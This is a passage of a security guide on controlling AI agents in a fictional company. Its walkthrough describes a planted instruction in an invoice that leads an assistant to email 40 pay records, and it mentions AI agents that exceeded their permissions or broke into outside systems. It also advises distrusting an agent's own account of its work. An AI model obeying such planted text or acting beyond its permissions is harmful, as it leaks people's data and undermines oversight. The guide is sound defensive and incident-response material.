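The best argument for giving a model judge more power is that people loosen strict rules when approval prompts annoy them. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions is better than a rule that allows nearly all of them.

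Both positions can be right if the written rules limit what the judge can approve. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the model takes over approvals that a person would otherwise give without widening the agent's standing permissions. Brennick can be stricter and send the judge only requests that its rules already allow, so that anyone who persuades the judge gets no access beyond what those rules permit.

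| Request | Written rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Email the pay table to an outsider | Refuse | Not consulted |
| Send a reset link to a new address | Refuse | Not consulted |
| Pay an invoice that matches an open order | Allow | Allows it if the payment fits the task |
| Renew the document-signing contract under last year's order | Allow | Should send it to a manager |

The last request justifies using a judge, because the rules allowed a commitment that nobody had decided to make. If the judge misses it too, Brennick pays for a contract it didn't want, up to the clerk's payment limit. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Brennick should have a person review any contract it couldn't afford to sign by mistake.

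## Agents the controls miss, and stopping one that has gone wrong

Brennick's gateway protects only the routes that pass through it. Complete mediation requires that there are no other routes, but employees and suppliers can open new ones without asking anyone.

### Ways round the gateway

Suppose an analyst at Brennick's northern warehouse built an agent last year to write a weekly overtime report. It reads the HR system with a key that a colleague lent her. The analyst has since left, but the agent still runs every Monday. Nobody put it on a list, so nobody thinks to switch it off. Other agents can also reach Brennick's data without going through the gateway.

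| Route | Example | Credential it uses | Where Brennick could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered agent | The overtime agent | A borrowed key | The HR system's list of active keys |
| A personal agent linked to a work account | Ines lets an AI service she pays for herself read her work mailbox | A token she approved | The mail system's list of outside apps |
| An agent working in an employee's session | A desktop agent opens the payroll page in Tomas's browser | Tomas's existing login | Records of the programs running on his laptop |
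| A supplier's agent | A chat agent on Brennick's website saves sales leads in the customer database | A token the supplier stores | The customer database's list of connected apps |

If the HR system accepts connections only from the gateway, the overtime agent stops working. That restriction doesn't help with the payroll page, because people still need to open it and it can't easily distinguish Tomas's clicks from his agent's. It also doesn't stop Ines's AI service, which connects directly to a mail service that accepts outside apps.

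### How common unregistered agents are

The most quoted figure comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents said their organization had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Despite the title, the figure doesn't show how many organizations have unknown agents now. Those that found agents may have since registered them or switched them off, and those that found none may not have looked. About half of respondents (51%) said such agents appear in internal automation or scripting environments, so some may be closer to scheduled scripts than to agents that choose their own tools. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body.

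Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The Alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the risk from agents that are no longer needed but keep their permissions, as the overtime agent did.

Two more surveys, both published by the Cloud Security Alliance in 2026, asked about ownership and identity. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to distinguish one stray script from a serious loss of control. In *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*, 43% relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under employees' identities. A third of respondents did not know how often their organization replaced agents' credentials.

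A company that sells a remedy paid for each survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

| Survey dates | Respondents | Sponsor | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and November 2025 | 445 | Zenity | Security and governance software for agents |
| January 2026 | 418 | Token Security | Software that finds agents and enforces policies on them |
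| January 2026 | 228 | Aembit | Access management for agents |

Sponsors' comments on their surveys can overstate the results. In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents reported that an agent had exceeded its intended permissions, and 8% said that agents never do. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", a figure that includes everyone who didn't answer "never".

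IBM (2026) reported on 602 companies that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of that group lacked proper AI access controls, which include role-based access and multifactor authentication (Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026)). Across all 602 companies, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data.

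The difference between 92% and 60% suggests that access controls help. But the two questions may have defined controls differently, and companies that neglect to control access to AI probably neglect other things too. The Ponemon Institute, which collected the data, didn't use a random sample, so the percentages describe only the companies it studied. IBM sponsored the study and sells identity and security products.

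IBM also reported that incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, rose from 20% to 43%. Cybersecurity Dive presents these figures as shares of security incidents, while Emerging Europe doesn't make clear what they are percentages of. Shadow AI also includes cases such as an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot, so the figures don't show how many unregistered agents there are.

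Only 29% of the companies IBM studied regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. Emerging Europe suggests searching network traffic, browser records, sign-in logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Each source misses something. Expense claims, for example, won't show the service Ines pays for herself, but the mail system's list of approved apps will. Once Brennick finds an agent, OpenAI advises recording its owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The overtime agent would have had no owner to record after its author left.

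### The theft of Drift's tokens

An agent that a company knows about can still let attackers bypass its controls. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Salesloft's customers used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens to enter those customers' Salesforce systems, without needing an employee's password or having to trick Drift's model.

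*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates it from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief first counted the records in the tables for customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main target. A token for a sales chat agent could therefore give the thief access to a company's cloud servers if someone had typed a key into a support case.

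The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft may have affected.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. A refresh token lets a program obtain a new access token when the old one expires, so revoking only the access tokens might have let the thief get new ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store and, according to the security company Field Effect, later disabled every connection to Salesloft's products.

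Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection, eight days after the first round of revocations. Drift held separate tokens for each system, so revoking its Salesforce tokens had not ended its access to email.

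Larsen and colleagues told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised, and to search their own records for passwords and keys and replace any they found. The second step is easy to forget, but if a support case contained a server password, the thief could still use it after Drift's tokens were revoked.

If Brennick's sales team had installed Drift, Brennick's gateway would have recorded none of the thief's requests, because they would have gone straight to Salesforce. Short-lived delegated tokens would not have helped much, because the thief also had refresh tokens. Narrower access would have helped more, since a website chat agent probably needs to add a sales contact but has little reason to export 10,000 support cases in one query.

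### An employee with an agent

An authorized employee can also use an agent to take data out of the company. DTEX, which sells software for detecting such behaviour, describes two simulations of this in *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*. The simulations used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and Dispatch, a feature for sending it instructions from a phone.

In the first, Cowork used a browser plugin to open Salesforce, where the user was already signed in, so it never had to log in. It had Salesforce's own agent summarize the sales deals most at risk, then pasted the summary into a draft email in Outlook. This took 24 minutes. In the second, Cowork put selected files into an archive and transferred it through its own connection to Anthropic's servers, which took 10 minutes.

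DTEX's two simulations don't fully support its conclusion that an agent controlled from a phone can find, gather and remove data and cover its tracks in under half an hour. The first simulation ended with an unsent draft, and DTEX describes no attempt to cover tracks in either. DTEX also gives no time for a person doing the same work, and an employee might well copy a summary into an email in less than 24 minutes.

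The agent lets the employee be somewhere else while it works, and it also leaves a confusing record. DTEX's monitoring software couldn't capture the instructions sent from the phone or directly detect which files Cowork had read. Windows attributed the new archive to its own core software, not to Cowork. Cowork started its programs in a consistent pattern that an analyst can recognize, but in a company that permits Cowork, ordinary work produces the same pattern all day.

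The simulations exploited no software flaw. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* treats them as a problem of governance and visibility. The article also says that a company that keeps no record of prompts may be unable to tell whether an employee, a planted instruction or the agent itself caused a leak. Carelessness may cost companies more than malice. In a 2026 Ponemon study for DTEX, careless employees accounted for the largest share of insider losses, through behavior such as uploading internal documents to unapproved AI tools (NetSec.news' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses*).

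Brennick can block browser plugins on the laptops it manages, as DTEX recommends, and refuse to open pay records on any other device. This closes the browser route for most staff but also blocks some useful tools, and Tomas can still photograph his screen.

### Why stopping and revoking are separate

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent's execution and revoking its authority are "separate operations", and that responders need to do both when an agent goes wrong.

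Stopping an agent ends the loop in which the harness calls the model and runs its tools. Tokens that the authorization server has already issued stay valid, and another service may hold one. Revoking a credential should make systems reject it, but it doesn't end the loop, so the agent may try a different tool. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

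| Response | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | New tool calls by this agent | Work it handed to another agent, and use of tokens that someone has copied |
| Revoke the task's credentials | Access to systems that check for revocation | The agent's attempts by other routes, and access to systems that wait for expiry |
| Do both | Both of the above | Harm already done, such as a delivered email or a copied password |

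In the Aembit survey, 49% of respondents said they contain agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, and 42% said they do so by shutting down the environment where the agent runs. The Cloud Security Alliance does not report how many gave both answers.

### The first hour at Brennick

Suppose Brennick has its gateway and delegated tokens but doesn't yet label data. Tomas asks the assistant to check the staffing agency's invoice against pay records, email the agency about any differences, and have the accounting agent look up last year's rates. The task legitimately involves reading pay records and emailing the agency. But an attacker has broken into the agency's mailbox and hidden an instruction in invoice 2208. The assistant follows it and emails the agency 40 complete pay records. At 10:20, a mail filter that reports suspicious messages but doesn't block them alerts Noor, the security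 engineer on duty.

These are the entries she will need, from four separate logs.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Harness | Task 7315 starts. User: Tomas. Agent: staff assistant. His message |
| 10:03 | Gateway | Task 7315 reads invoice 2208. Allowed |
| 10:04 | Gateway | Task 7315 reads 40 pay records. Allowed under the payroll rule |
| 10:05 | Gateway | Task 7315 emails the agency. Allowed under the supplier rule |
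| 10:05 | Mail server | Message 5521, sent with task 7315's credential, delivered with 40 records |
| 10:06 | Accounting agent | Lookup begins for task 7315 |

At 10:20, Noor cancels task 7315 in the harness. The harness can't cancel the accounting agent's lookup, so she asks the software supplier to do it. She then turns off the assistant's outside email for everyone, because another employee's session may have read the same invoice. Ines can still ask the assistant how much leave she has left. OpenAI likewise advises removing the narrowest risky capability. Noor copies the harness's record of the conversation before anyone restarts the server, since a restart may erase it.

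At 10:25, Noor tells the authorization server to stop issuing credentials for task 7315 and to revoke those it issued for the invoice, HR and mail systems. The accounting agent exchanged the token it was given for one of its own, so the supplier has to revoke that one. Noor then presents a revoked credential to each system to check that the system refuses it. If the HR system still accepts its credential, she blocks the task number there until the credential expires. She doesn't change Tomas's password, because the harness never gave the model his login and there is no sign that it was stolen.

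At 10:35, Noor traces the leak by searching all four logs for 7315. The matching entries link Tomas to the assistant, the assistant to the pay records, and the pay records to message 5521. Tomas asked only about differences, and invoice 2208 contains the hidden line, so a planted instruction caused the leak.

At 10:45, she searches the gateway's log for every other task that read invoice 2208. She also removes the invoice from the shared folder, the search index and the assistant's saved memory, because otherwise the assistant could read the line again the next day.

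**At 11:00, Noor assesses the harm.** OpenAI advises judging severity by the blast radius and by what the agent completed, so she separates the attempts that the gateway blocked from the actions that took effect, which include message 5521. She phones the agency on the number Brennick has on file, because the attacker may be reading its email. Someone also has to tell the 40 employees.

If Brennick had kept the shared service account it used at first, Noor would have had no task number to trace. Revoking the account's key would have stopped the assistant for the whole company, and Noor might have hesitated to do that based on one alert.

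Some of these steps can run without Noor. OpenAI would automate only containment measures that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Brennick could have the harness cancel a single task when the mail filter raises an alert, and let Noor decide whether to turn off email for everyone.

### Logs that someone can trust

The assistant's report to Tomas might read, "I've sent the agency two questions about the invoice." Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises companies never to use an agent's account of its work as their record, and to rely instead on system-level logs kept out of the agent's reach (ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*). The Drift thief deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate what the thief had read.

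A full log is not enough if nobody notices what is in it. OpenAI's agents recently broke into other organizations' systems, including that of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". At Brennick, the mail filter sent its alert 15 minutes after the records had left.

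Keeping every prompt also creates a new store of sensitive text. Noor needed Tomas's message and the invoice to find the cause, but she didn't need another copy of 40 pay records in the log. OpenAI recommends logging references and the details of each decision while limiting the content. Brennick could log the number and version of each document the assistant reads and leave the documents in their original folders, with the same permissions.

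OpenAI also recommends deciding in advance who responds, how to stop unsafe work, and what has to happen before an agent may resume. It suggests practising this with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Brennick can run that drill with invented pay records and time how long it takes until every system rejects the task's credentials. It should then repeat the drill with the overtime agent. Cancelling a task in the harness won't stop a program that runs outside it, so someone at Brennick has to know which key to revoke.
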